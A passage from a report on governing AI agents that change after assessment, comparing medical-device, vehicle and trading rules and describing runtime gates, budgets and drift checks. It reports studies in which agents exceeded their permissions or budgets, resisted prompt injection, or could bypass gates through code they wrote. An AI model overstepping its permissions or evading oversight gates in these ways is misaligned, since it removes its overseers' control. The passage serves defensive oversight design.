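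Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams tested the finished program less often, noticed harm less often and were less likely to fix the harm they did notice. Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but the difference fell to 4 points once the analysis accounted for those three behaviours. The explanation fitted the news task less well.

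Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification for the whole system with a safety lead, one coding agent with authority to change any file. In the hiring example, this might mean making one subagent responsible for the whole shortlist, because all three may do their own jobs well while no one checks whether the selection is fair. The study covered only Claude models.

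Agents working for different people have further problems. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one coordinating agent for everybody with a separate agent for each user, in 77 scenarios where several users shared something scarce, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. In the computing scenarios, separate Opus 5 agents that could message one another achieved 30% of the best possible result, against 64% for the coordinator.

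In scenarios about group orders and bookings, one user made a special request, such as eating early because of medication. The request was almost always sent to the agent that placed the order, but when that agent ordered, it had the request in view only 47% to 67% of the time. The researchers then reran failed cases with a check outside the model that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 teams honoured the request in 73% of these cases, compared with 46% when the cases were rerun without the check.

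Combining agents can improve results. When Paliskara and colleagues gave teams in the clinic scenarios better instructions on urgent bookings, the success rate of Opus 5 teams rose from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%. Tests of single agents would not have predicted either team result.

Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, uses 847 simulated workflows to project that, over longer periods, the success rate of groups of agents falls from 87% to 51% once their behaviour has drifted far enough. These figures suggest what a vendor should monitor, but they are not evidence of how quickly real agents deteriorate, because Rath specified the simulated workflows' rules and correct answers.

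### What can be proved about combinations

Two formal results from 2026 show why testing the parts separately, however carefully, cannot in general establish that the combination is safe. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, gives an example of two agents, each with an ability that is harmless alone but produces a forbidden result when combined with the other's. Each agent passes a safety check, but the pair fails. The example is deliberately simple, and Spera acknowledges that security researchers have long known about this kind of problem.

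Spera examined 900 recorded or constructed multi-tool tasks from two public benchmarks to see how common such dependencies are. In 42.6% of the tasks, some step needed several earlier results together. This figure measures how often the structure occurs, not how often it causes harm, and an automated rule was used to identify the structure in the larger dataset.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) proves that a list of approved agents cannot exactly identify the safe pairs. The proof can be explained with four agents, two senders and two receivers. One sender transmits code 1 and the other transmits code 2. One receiver does something dangerous only when it receives code 1, and the other only when it receives code 2.

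1. Sender 1 is safe with receiver 2, so both must be on the list.
2. Sender 2 is safe with receiver 1, so they must be on it too.
3. All four are now approved, but sender 1 and receiver 1 are dangerous together.

A regulator could still keep a stricter list that excluded both receivers, but this would also ban some harmless pairs. Testing each receiver with every code it might get would reveal the danger, which is a good reason to test agents with messages from other agents as well as requests from users. Such tests would still miss cases where two agents each carry out a harmless half of a dangerous computation.

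The whole group can be checked in principle if its memory and messages are finite, but the work grows very quickly with the number of agents. Ten agents with 1,000 possible states each have up to 10³⁰ joint states. Franco and Gershenson show that checking the group can be intractable even when each agent is simple enough to check completely.

### Claims that carry over

Some guarantees are still possible despite these results. For example, a spending cap can hold for any combination of agents if something outside the models enforces it. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) describes one agent that may spend $45,000 and another that may spend $60,000, each aware only of its own situation. If the company's limit is $100,000, each agent can conclude that its own purchase is acceptable, but together they exceed the limit by $5,000.

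Now suppose both agents must pay through a single gateway, which keeps the running total and blocks any payment that would exceed the limit. The total starts within the limit, and each permitted payment keeps it within the limit, so the total can never exceed it. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) uses this kind of step-by-step proof for safety rules in general. The limit holds whichever models the agents run on and whatever they tell each other, provided that no payment bypasses the gateway and each request accurately describes the payment. The agents could still exceed the limit if they had a second company card that did not go through the gateway.

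Limits on where data may go can also carry over when data is combined. In a system built by Jiang and colleagues, each piece of data has a list of permitted destinations, and anything made from several pieces may go only to destinations on all their lists. If salaries may appear only on an internal screen and public news may go anywhere, a summary of both may appear only on that screen. They prove that no chain of tools can add a destination that one of the sources lacked, unless someone expressly authorises an exception. The proof assumes that the system detects every transfer and has accurate descriptions of the tools. In one set of tests, the system blocked every attack when it had expert descriptions of the tools, but only 27% when it had naive ones.

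Nannini and colleagues similarly identify restricting an agent's privileges outside the model as a particular cybersecurity challenge for agents. Applied to the hiring agent, the distinction looks like this:

| Claim | Does it hold for a new combination? |
|---|---|
| The agent spends at most €500 per vacancy | Yes, if every payment goes through one gateway |
| CVs go only to two approved vendors | Yes, if a check outside the model covers every transfer, including summaries |
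| The licence reader cannot delete files | Yes, if the operating system prevents it, but another tool might delete them because of its output |
| The ranking agrees with recruiters 88% of the time | Only if applicants, inputs and components remain similar enough |
| The model refuses to rank people by age | Not reliably, because each subagent may see only part of the request |
| Each subagent does its own job correctly | Yes at best for the separate jobs, but the shortlist may still be unfair |

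The claims that carry over most reliably from the parts to the combination are those that limit the agent's actions, whatever the model produces. These limits cannot guarantee accuracy or fairness, which depend on what the model produces from particular inputs. For example, an agent could stay within its budget, send every CV to an approved vendor and still reject every applicant over 55.

### Testing whole tasks

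A vendor can get better evidence about accuracy and fairness by testing whole tasks. *ChainFuzzer* (2026) searches for vulnerabilities that appear only across several tool calls. For example, an agent might find a software patch online, download it, save it as a script and run it. Each step is reasonable for the task, but the patch may be malicious. Jiang and colleagues report that this method found 365 such vulnerabilities across 19 of 20 real applications.

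The vendor can draw tasks at random from ordinary use instead of testing all 24.3 million sequences, so that common combinations appear often in the sample. If 3,000 such tasks produce no failures, the vendor can be about 95% confident that fewer than one task in 1,000 fails. This calculation assumes that the tasks are a fair sample and that the tests recognise failures, but the steps within a task don't have to be independent.

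A sample of tasks can still miss rare combinations. Suppose one task in 10,000 leads the agent to combine two tools in a way that leaks applicants' addresses. A sample of 3,000 tasks has about a 74% chance of missing the leak. If the vendor's 500 customers each run 200 tasks a month, it will happen about ten times a month. The sample also tests the agent only with the model and tools it has at the time, and either may change later.

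## Changes approved in advance for medical devices, vehicles and trading algorithms

Makers of medical devices, vehicles and trading software also change their products after testing them, and their regulators have worked for years on which changes need new approval. For medical devices and vehicles, an outside body usually approves the product, and the manufacturer must work out whether that approval still covers a later change. Trading firms in the EU approve their own algorithms but must limit what each one can do while it runs.

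### Change plans for medical AI in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must authorise many medical devices before they are sold. The manufacturer must apply again before it makes a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or a major change to the intended use. A company that retrains its AI model every few months could therefore have to apply several times a year. In December 2022 Congress wrote an alternative into law, the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes future changes in an application for the device, and if the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

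FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts:

- The *description of modifications* lists each planned change, how often it will happen, whether people or software will carry it out, and whether it will reach every device or only some sites.
- The *modification protocol* explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it, with pass marks fixed in advance.
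- The *impact assessment* sets out the benefits and risks of the changes and how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

The current version, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), keeps this structure.

The FDA recommends that a plan contain only a few specific changes, each of which the manufacturer can test. The changes must keep the device within its intended use. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer decides whether a finished change fits it and records the reasons. A device that departs from its plan generally counts as adulterated and misbranded, and the FDA can have it seized. Changing the plan itself usually requires a new application. The AI Act similarly exempts changes determined in advance, but no regulator approves a recruiting vendor's plan.

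The 2024 guidance includes invented examples on both sides of the line:

| Device and authorised plan | What the manufacturer does | New application? |
|---|---|---|
| Software that analyses photographs of skin lesions; the plan allows phones and tablets whose cameras meet a minimum specification | Adds two phones that meet the specification and pass the tests | No |
| The same software and plan | Adds a thermographic camera | Yes, the plan does not mention one |
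| Software that recommends ventilator settings; the plan allows retraining for one group of patients | Retrains as planned, but has to test against a different reference standard | Yes, the test did not follow the protocol |
| Software that detects when a patient becomes unstable; the plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms | Finds that the retrained model can also predict instability in advance, and wants to claim this as a use | Yes, the plan covers neither the claim nor a way to test it |

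The last example is the most relevant to agents, because nobody planned the new ability and the manufacturer only noticed it after retraining. But it depends on the manufacturer wanting to claim the ability as a use, and an agent's vendor may never notice a new ability, let alone advertise it.

The same plan compares each retrained model with the original device, not with the previous version. The retrained model is allowed to miss more cases than the original did, but only up to a fixed margin, so small declines from one update to the next cannot add up unnoticed.

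The FDA will also consider plans under which software makes the changes itself, even continuously, and suggests that manufacturers set clear boundaries for such updates. A plan can also allow local changes, so that a device adapts to one hospital's patients and differs from copies in other hospitals. An agent that changes itself on one customer's computers would need a plan that allows both automatic and local changes. The manufacturer would have to state which local conditions justify a change and link each change to a test.

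### Significant software changes in the EU

The EU's Medical Device Coordination Group, a committee of national authorities, published a flowchart for software changes in its *Guidance on significant changes regarding the transitional provision under Article 120* (2023). The guidance applies only to devices approved under the EU's older directives. Manufacturers may keep selling these devices until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the type, as long as they do not significantly change the design or intended purpose. If they do, they have to certify the changed device under the current Medical Device Regulation before selling it.

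A software change is significant if the answer to any of these questions is yes:

- Does it introduce a new operating system or component, or a major change to one?
- Does it alter the architecture, the database structure or an algorithm?
- Does it replace a required user input with a closed loop, in which the software acts on its own readings?
- Does it add a user interface, a medical feature, a connection to other equipment or a new way of presenting data?
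- Does it make the balance of benefit and risk worse?

The manufacturer answers the questions and must justify its answers with evidence. If a notified body (an independent organisation that certifies devices) issued the original certificate, it verifies the conclusion and can confirm in writing that the certificate remains valid. Repairing an error so that the device meets its original specification is not significant, and neither is a security update, provided the balance of benefit and risk does not worsen. A move from Windows 10 to Windows 11 is significant if it requires the manufacturer to modify the device's own software.

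Suppose an insulin pump suggests a dose and the patient presses a button to accept it. An update that only calculates the same dose faster is not a significant change, but one that delivers the dose without waiting for the button is, even if every dose stays the same, because it makes the pump a closed-loop system. Adding a wireless link to a glucose monitor is also significant. Developers can make similar changes to an AI agent by removing an approval step or connecting a new tool, without changing the model.

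The flowchart is stricter than the text around it. It classes any change to an algorithm as significant, while the text accepts changes that affect how the device is controlled but not diagnosis or treatment. The flowchart refers readers to the text for details, so the text is probably the better guide.

CERRE suggests that the Commission could draw on this flowchart and its examples when it explains substantial modification under the AI Act. The format would help vendors, who now have a definition but no official examples. The content may transfer less well, because MDCG was deciding when a device should lose the benefit of older rules. Its guidance therefore fits the AI Act's exemption for systems already on sale, which uses similar wording, better than it fits substantial modification. The guidance is not binding, even for medical devices.

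### Identification numbers for vehicle software

Authorities approve vehicles by type. They test a representative vehicle, and the manufacturer then builds copies of it. A later software update can alter the brakes of a car that its owner bought years ago, so a rule that applied only at the sale would not cover it. The UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) covers such updates, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/2236* (2022) added it to the EU's requirements for type approval.

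A manufacturer needs a certificate for the way it manages software updates before it can apply for approval of a vehicle type. *Software updates*, by the Dutch vehicle authority RDW, describes how this works in the Netherlands. RDW or a testing body it designates audits the manufacturer's process, and RDW issues a certificate for up to three years. If the certificate later expires, vehicle types already approved stay approved.

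The UN (2021) requires the manufacturer to be able to identify every version of the relevant software, check that the version on a component matches the one on record, and find out which other systems depend on the one it is updating. The last requirement would have helped the hospital whose ward monitor relied on another vendor's risk scores. It is easier to meet in a car, where one manufacturer is responsible for the whole vehicle.

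Approved software can carry an identification number for each UN regulation it helps the vehicle meet, so the braking and steering software have different numbers. In an example from Law Insider's *Rx Software Identification Number (RXSWIN) definition*, an update to the braking software leads the authority to extend the vehicle's approval, and the manufacturer must then give that software a new number. An inspector can therefore tell which approved functions have changed without reading the code.

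Before an update, the manufacturer assesses whether the update adds or changes functions of the approved vehicle, and keeps a record of the assessment. UNECE lists three things to consider: whether entries in the approval file need to change, whether earlier test results no longer cover the vehicle, and whether any changed function affects the approval. If the approval is affected, the authority decides whether to extend it and may require more tests.

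Suppose an update makes an electric car slow down more sharply when the driver lifts a foot off the accelerator. The stopping distance with the brake pedal is unchanged, so the main braking test may still hold. But the file may describe the old setting, and nobody has tested how the car behaves on ice with the new one. This update probably needs an extension, whereas a new map colour does not. That is true even if the manufacturer changed only a number, because the regulation's definition of a software update includes a change of configuration parameters. Under a similar definition, a retailer that changed the scoring weights of its recruitment system would have updated it, though the update might not need approval.

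The numbering system is still growing. A working paper summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* interprets the revised regulation as requiring a number for every approval that the manufacturer assesses during an update, unless the manufacturer plans no updates for that system. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations* (2026) describes a plan to add software numbers to the regulations on braking, steering and automated driving.

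According to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks these negotiations, Germany reported a case in which one authority had certified the update process and another had approved the vehicle, which made assessment and enforcement harder. Germany proposed that the same authority do both. The UK warned in its comments of huge consequences for manufacturers that work with several authorities.

### Limits on trading algorithms

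An algorithm that trades shares can do great damage in minutes, before a regulator can intervene. The EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/589 therefore requires both testing before release and controls during operation.

Before a firm deploys a trading system, algorithm or strategy, or makes a "substantial update" to one, it must test it, and a person designated by senior management must authorise the deployment or update. No regulator approves the algorithm in advance, and the regulation does not define a substantial update. The tests should show that the algorithm does not behave in unintended ways, follows the trading venue's rules and keeps working in stressed markets. For each material change to the software, the firm records what changed, when, who made the change and who approved it.

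Before deployment, the firm also sets limits on the price, value and number of the algorithm's orders, the positions it builds up, and the number of financial instruments it trades and venues it uses. While the algorithm runs, separate controls block orders that are too large or too far from the market price. If a strategy repeats the same trade too many times, the system disables it until a designated member of staff turns it back on. Monitoring software must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem. The firm also needs a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders.

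The combination is useful for an algorithm that re-estimates every night how strongly it should react to price movements. If the firm tested the algorithm across a wide range of values, a new value within that range is probably routine, while a new method of estimation looks more like a substantial update. The firm might misjudge which kind of change it is making, but the limits apply either way. If the maximum order is €50,000 and the maximum position is €2 million, the algorithm reaches its limit after 40 purchases of the maximum size. If the price then falls by 5%, the firm loses €100,000. It could lose more if the algorithm repeatedly buys high and sells low, so it also needs the limit on repeated trades.

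The American broker Knight Capital lost money in this way in August 2012, before the EU rules existed. A technician copied new code to seven of the firm's eight servers. On the eighth, an old function started up and kept sending orders after it had filled the customers' requests. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into some four million trades, and the firm lost more than $460 million. Staff trying to fix the problem removed the new code from the seven working servers, which increased the losses. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found that the firm lacked adequate controls to catch and stop the orders. A hard limit on orders would have helped, but a clearer definition of "substantial update" would not, because the firm knew it was updating its software.

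### Applying these rules to agents

All these rules assume that a known company makes a distinct change and can describe it beforehand. When the recruiting agent installs its unlisted licence reader, the vendor does not know that anything has changed. If each sector's rules applied to the agent, they would give different results:

| Rules | Who would decide | Likely result for the licence reader |
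|---|---|---|
| FDA change plan | The regulator in advance, then the vendor | New application, unless the plan covers such tools and the vendor follows its test protocol |
| MDCG flowchart | The vendor, with a notified body checking | Significant, as a new component |
| UN Regulation 156 | The vendor, then the approval authority | Extension needed if the earlier ranking tests no longer cover the agent |
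| EU trading rules | A person designated by senior management | Internal approval if the update is substantial; limits apply in any case |

The medical flowchart would not work for agents that install tools freely, because almost every new tool is a new component or a new connection. The FDA's skin-lesion example is more promising. Its plan describes acceptable phones by what their cameras can do, so it can cover a phone that did not exist when the FDA authorised the plan. A pass mark for document readers would work in the same way.

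In the FDA's example, however, the manufacturer tests each phone before allowing it. An agent that needs a new tool during a task would have to run the test itself or wait for the vendor to do it. Such waits might be rare. If the vendor's 500 customers all draw on the same 300 tools, their 12,000 installations a year require only 300 tests, plus a new one whenever a tool changes. The first customer to need an untested tool would wait a day or so.

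Identification numbers could also be useful. The vendor might give one number to everything that affects rankings, including the model, the standing instructions and the document readers, and another to the software that drafts letters. A new letter template would then not change the first number. But a car manufacturer assigns a new number when it releases an update, whereas an agent can save a note, such as one saying that recruits from a certain suburb leave early, without anyone releasing anything. The vendor would have to treat saved notes as part of the numbered software, or stop the agent from using them in rankings.

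The trading rules suit agents best, because limits work even if nobody notices that the agent has changed. For example, the recruiting agent might be allowed to reject 20 applicants a day before a person has to review its decisions. A kill function is harder to copy, because in trading it cancels pending orders but cannot reverse completed trades, and a rejection letter cannot be unsent. The vendor could hold each letter for 24 hours so that it can still be cancelled. The function would also have to stop the screening program that runs every night after the agent has finished. Trading firms must be able to identify which algorithm sent each order, and an agent's vendor would need a similar record of the programs its agent has created.

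Internal approval transfers less well to recruitment. A trading firm usually loses its own money when an algorithm fails, so the person who signs off has a strong reason to be careful. In recruitment, rejected applicants bear most of the loss, yet the provider assesses its own system. The AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to stop it, but it doesn't require providers to cap how many applicants the system can reject before someone stops it.

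## Checking at run time that an agent stays within what was assessed

A daily cap on rejections works only if software outside the agent counts them and blocks any above the limit. The same software could enforce the other conditions the provider's assessment assumed, such as which tools and models the agent uses. The agent would then stay within the conditions under which its rankings were tested.

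### The envelope as a list

Software can check that an agent stays within its assessed limits only if each limit is defined precisely. A program can compare a request with "document reader, version 2.3", but not with "suitable document tools". *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, an announcement by Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI), recommends similar limits: restricted access to tools and data, approved services, and points at which a person must agree.

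Suppose the software company draws up this list for the recruiting agent it assessed for warehouse jobs:

| Entry | Setting | Effect in the hiring example |
|---|---|---|
| Tools and versions | Spreadsheet tool 4.2 and two tested document readers | Step 1 goes ahead, but the agent cannot install the unlisted licence reader |
| Models | One main model and one ranking model, at fixed versions | The agent cannot use the outside model in step 3 or rank with the one it fine-tunes in step 6 |
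| Data | CVs may go only to the firm's server and the listed ranking model | No other vendor receives them |
| Permissions | Read applications, edit the shortlist, send letters; no deleting | No tool can delete an applicant's photographs |
| Subagents | At most five, one level deep, on listed models | The subagent that runs on a different model does not start |
| Spending | €1,000 per vacancy | Payments stop at the limit |
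| Human approval | Before any rejection letter or scheduled program | The nightly screening program waits for a manager |

### How the gate decides

A gate is a program that every action must pass through before it takes effect. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, places it outside the model, because a model can ignore an instruction such as "always ask before deleting". If the recruiting agent tries to install the licence reader, the gate works roughly like this:

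1. The model produces a request to install the tool, and the agent's software sends the request to the gate instead of the registry.
2. The gate identifies the agent and the task, and looks up the envelope for them.
3. It compares the tool, version, data, destination and cost with the list, and adds the cost to the running total.
4. If everything matches, the gate allows the action. If something is missing from the list or forbidden, it refuses. If the list requires approval, it holds the action and asks a person.
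5. It records the request and the decision, then returns the result to the agent.

In Muruaga's design, the gate blocks every action if it cannot reach the log. Each human approval works once and covers one exact action, so a manager's approval of one rejection letter does not cover any others.

The option to hold an action matters because a gate often can't determine the action's purpose. *Kairos* (2026) points out that a gate limited to yes or no must either refuse some legitimate work or let some attacks through. Holding a rejection letter for an hour does little harm, but holding a database query stops the agent if it needs the result to continue. The gate also has to notify the agent when it refuses an action. Otherwise the agent may continue as if the action had gone through.

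The gate must check every action, because a check made only at start-up goes out of date. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from cybersecurity agencies in five countries, warns that attackers can exploit an old "allow" decision.

Agents also exceed their permissions without an attacker's help. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) reports tests in which malicious instructions were planted where three models would read them. None of the models pursued the attacker's goal in 209 conclusive tests, yet without a gate they made 57 changes outside the permissions derived from a reference solution. Two kinds of gate blocked every such attempt. Some of the blocked actions may have been harmless, because a task can have more than one good solution.

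Muruaga tested a gate by inserting an attacker's tool calls directly into an agent's work. The gate cut the success rate of data theft from between 75% and 100% to zero in all four test settings. Across 949 other test cases, it lowered the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person could approve held actions, and by 13.9 points when nobody could.

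### Permissions and budgets for subagents

A subagent should receive no permission that its parent lacks. *DelegateGuard* (2026) applies this rule to the subagent's purpose, data, operations and destinations, and lowers the number of further levels of subagents it may create. In the hiring example, the main agent could let the reference checker email referees without letting it read CVs. If the main agent tried to let the checker send data to a website that the main agent could not use, the gate would block this before the checker started.

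When a request is too broad, *L3M* (2026) refuses all of it, while Muruaga's gate grants only the part that the parent's permissions cover. Trimming the request lets the work continue, but the subagent may then fail halfway through because it lacks a permission it needs to follow its instructions.

Stopping the main agent doesn't necessarily stop its subagents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists this as a separate risk, since the subagents may continue with nobody watching. *AgentCap* (2026) addresses it with software that, each time it checks a subagent's permission, also checks the permissions of every parent above it and refuses the action if anyone has withdrawn any of them. If the nightly screening program held its permissions this way, the firm could disable it by withdrawing the main agent's permissions.

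Spending limits need a stricter rule than permissions to read. Three subagents can read the same file without using it up, but they cannot all spend the same money. Suppose a parent with a €1,000 limit starts three subagents:

| | Parent | Subagent A | Subagent B | Subagent C | Most they can spend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied limit | €1,000 | €1,000 | €1,000 | €1,000 | €4,000 |
| Shared limit, divided | €250 | €300 | €300 | €150 | €1,000 |

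If a manager authorises an agent to spend €1,000 and each of its three subagents gets a copy of that limit, the group can spend €4,000 without any agent breaking its own limit. If each subagent started three more, thirteen agents could spend €13,000. L3M prevents this by lending each subagent part of its parent's balance. *AESP* (2026), a payment protocol for agents, sets aside each subagent's limit from its parent's remaining budget and also charges the parent for everything the subagent spends.

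Agents can overspend even a correctly divided budget if messages get lost. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, describe a failure that could happen here too. Subagent A sends a €300 payment for a job advertisement, but the confirmation never arrives. The software treats the payment as failed and gives the €300 to subagent B, which spends it. Then A's payment goes through. If the agents spend the rest of the budget as well, the total reaches €1,300.

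Zhu and Wang propose keeping the €300 reserved until there is reliable evidence of what happened to the payment. They prove that this keeps the total within the limit, provided that every payment goes through the gateway and the gateway's records are accurate. However, some money may stay blocked permanently.

Before an action runs, the gate also has to reserve the most the action could use from the budget, because a check afterwards can come too late. In *Agent Contracts* (2026), subagents' budgets never added up to more than their parent's in 50 trials. But one agent with a limit of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the software stopped it.

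### Judging the sequence of actions

A gate that checks each action separately would not stop the agent that emails out confidential salaries through a series of permitted steps. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, propose judging each action in light of the path, meaning the steps the agent has already taken. Each policy is a function

π(A, P, s, Σ) → [0, 1],

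where A is the agent, P its path so far, s the action it proposes, and Σ a shared record of what the organisation's agents have done. The result is the estimated probability that the action would break the policy. An ordinary permission list is a special case that uses only the agent and the type of action.

The shared record helps when a violation involves two agents. Suppose one subagent reads applicants' health information to arrange accessible interviews, and another ranks applicants. A policy could stop the first from sending anything to the second, even though each is allowed to use its own data.

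The gate combines the policies' scores into the probability of at least one violation:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…

Say the recruiting agent has opened a file with a sensitivity of 3 out of 5 and is about to email a referee. A policy against leaks scores this action at 0.6. Another policy limits the length of tasks, and the agent has used 40 of its 200 steps, so that score is 0.2. The combined score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.68. The firm might allow actions below 0.3, ask a manager about those between 0.3 and 0.9, and block the rest. Approval becomes part of the path, so later scores can depend on it.

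Kaptein and colleagues then set a risk budget for all the agents together. The organisation tries to get as much useful work done as possible while keeping the expected number of violations below a limit, such as 0.1. If 500 tasks each finish with a score of 0.0002, they use up that budget exactly. The aim includes useful work because a gate that blocked everything would never exceed its budget.

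The calculated risk can be no more reliable than the scores behind it, and Kaptein and colleagues concede that nobody yet has the data to turn those scores into real probabilities. The 0.6 above means that the file is fairly sensitive, not that the email has a 60% chance of leaking it. Combining many policies makes the problem worse. Twenty policies that each score 0.05 give a combined score of 64%, but if they all react to the same fact, the true risk may still be about 5%. The paper reports no experiments, and two of its authors work for Kyvvu, the company behind its example system.

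Yes-or-no rules about the path avoid the calibration problem, and Muruaga's results suggest that they work if the list of banned action pairs is complete. His gate banned pairs such as reading confidential data and then sending something outside. It blocked all 544 data-theft attempts in one benchmark, but when he removed a single pair from the list, 39.9% succeeded. The gate also loses its record of the path when a session ends. An agent could read addresses in one session, save them in its memory and email them in the next, unless the gate tracks where the agent's saved notes came from.

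### Snapshots and drift

An agent's memory is hard to put on a fixed list because it is supposed to change. This is one reason to take the snapshots that Nannini and colleagues recommend, which record versions of the agent's tools, memory and policies. Without them, a provider cannot tell drift from ordinary variation in the model's output.

Suppose 20% of the applicants the agent shortlists in March come from a distant suburb, and 14% in June. The difference could be chance, or different people may have applied. It could also come from the agent's saved note about that suburb. With snapshots, the vendor can find out:

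1. In March, it runs the saved agent many times on one fixed set of invented applications. The suburb's share usually falls between 17% and 23%.
2. In June, it runs the current agent on the same applications. A share of 14% is outside the usual range.
3. It then runs the June agent with the March memory. If the share returns to about 20%, the memory caused the change. If not, the vendor restores the old tools or the old model in turn.

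*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) recommends the same kind of baseline, which holds the model, configuration, tools and starting memory fixed. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) likewise counts a difference as drift only if it exceeds the variation between repeated runs of the same setup. The third step may be impossible if the developer has withdrawn the old version of the model.

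Keeping snapshots can also conflict with data protection law, because an agent's memory may contain details about applicants. Nannini and colleagues report that the Spanish data protection authority wants strict retention periods for such memory and a way to erase personal data from it. The vendor may therefore have to delete the March snapshot before anyone notices the problem in June.

A check that takes less work uses a hash, a short code that is calculated from a file and changes whenever the file does. *KYA* (2026) hashes 18 settings, including the agent's instructions, tools and model, and alerts an operator when any of them changes. This would detect a new line in the instructions immediately, but would not show whether the line affects the rankings.

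Any alarm based on behaviour has to trade missed drift against false alarms. Suppose the suburb's share varies around 20% in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, and the vendor tests 500 customers' agents once a day:

| Alarm threshold | False alarms per day if no agent has drifted | Chance of detecting a real fall to 17% in one test |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points from 20% | 23 | 50% |
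| 4.5 points from 20% | 1 | 16% |
| 1.5 points from 20%, averaging nine runs | 1 | Over 99% |

Averaging improves both figures but requires nine times as many runs. It also can't detect a change that doesn't affect the results for the test applications, such as a note about a suburb where none of the invented applicants live.

### Certificates that components exchange

A snapshot shows how an agent has changed, but there is no history to compare for a tool the agent has never used. Safety engineers faced a similar problem with farm machinery. A modern baler can control the speed and steering of the tractor that pulls it, and the two may come from different manufacturers. *WAP* (Schneider, Trapp and colleagues, 2021; first published in 2015) reports that such products worked only in pairs that the manufacturers had analysed together, because there were too many combinations to test.

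They propose conditional safety certificates. Before release, experts certify what a component guarantees and what it demands from other components in return. The certificate is machine-readable, so the components can check one another when a farmer connects them:

1. The tractor, which depends on no other component, reports its guarantees, such as how reliably it prevents unexpected acceleration.
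2. The baler compares these with its own demands. It can also use evidence from the field, such as a satellite position showing whether there are houses nearby.
3. The system runs at the highest level of automation whose demands are all met.

In Schneider and colleagues' example of a tractor and baler, full automation is allowed anywhere if the tractor offers the strongest guarantees, and only in certain areas if its guarantees are weaker. If it offers neither, the baler falls back to a very limited mode, for instance without automatic steering. The approach builds on John Rushby's earlier work on moving part of certification into operation, according to *Using Models at Runtime to Address Assurance for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2015).

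Certificates could have prevented the hiring agent's mix-up over the licence's expiry date. The ranking model's certificate would require dates in one standard format. Since the licence reader was not guaranteed to produce that format, the agent would ask a manager to check the licences instead.

This works only if someone thinks to include the date format and toolmakers agree on how to describe it. Schneider and colleagues expect each industry to standardise these terms, but acknowledge that their method was still immature. They also want experts or independent bodies to issue the certificates, but few developers of free tools could afford that. Fairness is harder to certify than a date format because it depends on who applies.

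### Changes and actions that the gate misses

A certificate or an approved version number is no longer reliable if the tool behind it changes. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly tested 59 real tools over eleven weeks. Seven began to give different responses, even though the researchers had fixed the version numbers. A hash of a tool's description would not reveal such a change, because the description can stay the same.

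Chen and colleagues instead store a trusted tool's answers to sample requests and later repeat some of the requests without warning. The software company could do this with its 200 sample licences. In one experiment, the software had to pick the genuine tool from among impostors with the same description. When it had to choose every time, it chose wrongly in 4.4% of cases. A stricter rule made no mistakes but reached a decision in only 15.3% of cases. Neither rule would catch a tool that reads every licence correctly but secretly sends copies elsewhere.

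An agent that can write and run code may also get around the gate. The nightly screening program could contact an outside model directly, without making a tool call that the gate can check. Kaptein and colleagues suggest confining such code to a controlled environment. For example, the firm could force all of the program's network traffic through the gate. Even then, the gate will allow actions that are each permitted but together produce an unfair shortlist, unless someone has written a rule against that result.

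The list may also be too broad. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that organisations often grant excessive permissions when they design a system. In their example, a company gives a purchasing agent wide access to finance, email and contracts, and reviews this access only when the agent is first deployed. An attacker then takes over a minor tool and uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments, all of which a gate enforcing those permissions would have allowed.

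The software company would have the same problem if its list allowed "any tool in the public registry". The agent could install the licence reader without leaving its envelope, and the log would show no violation, although nobody had tested the tool. Leaving the envelope would at least prompt someone to check for a substantial modification, though it would not by itself prove one. To keep untested tools off the list, the company could attach a test result to every entry and remove those that have none, but its customers would then face more refusals.

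## Ways to define a new deployment, compared

A list of assessed tools and permissions shows when an agent has gone beyond them, but not which departures should require retesting. Lawmakers could define a new deployment in at least seven ways. Each definition below names an event after which a provider could no longer rely on its old assessment and would have to repeat at least the affected parts.

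### Five criteria

A good definition should meet five conditions:

- *Observable.* A person or a program can tell that the event has happened when it happens.
- *Tied to risk.* The event tends to occur when harm has become more likely or more severe.
- *Hard to split.* Nobody can avoid the rule by dividing a large change into small ones, or one task among several agents.
- *Workable.* Providers can carry out the number of reassessments it requires.
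- *Assigned.* It identifies a person or company that has to act.

These conditions conflict. For example, a rule that counts more events is harder to avoid by splitting, but it also requires more reassessments.

### Actions, versions and configurations

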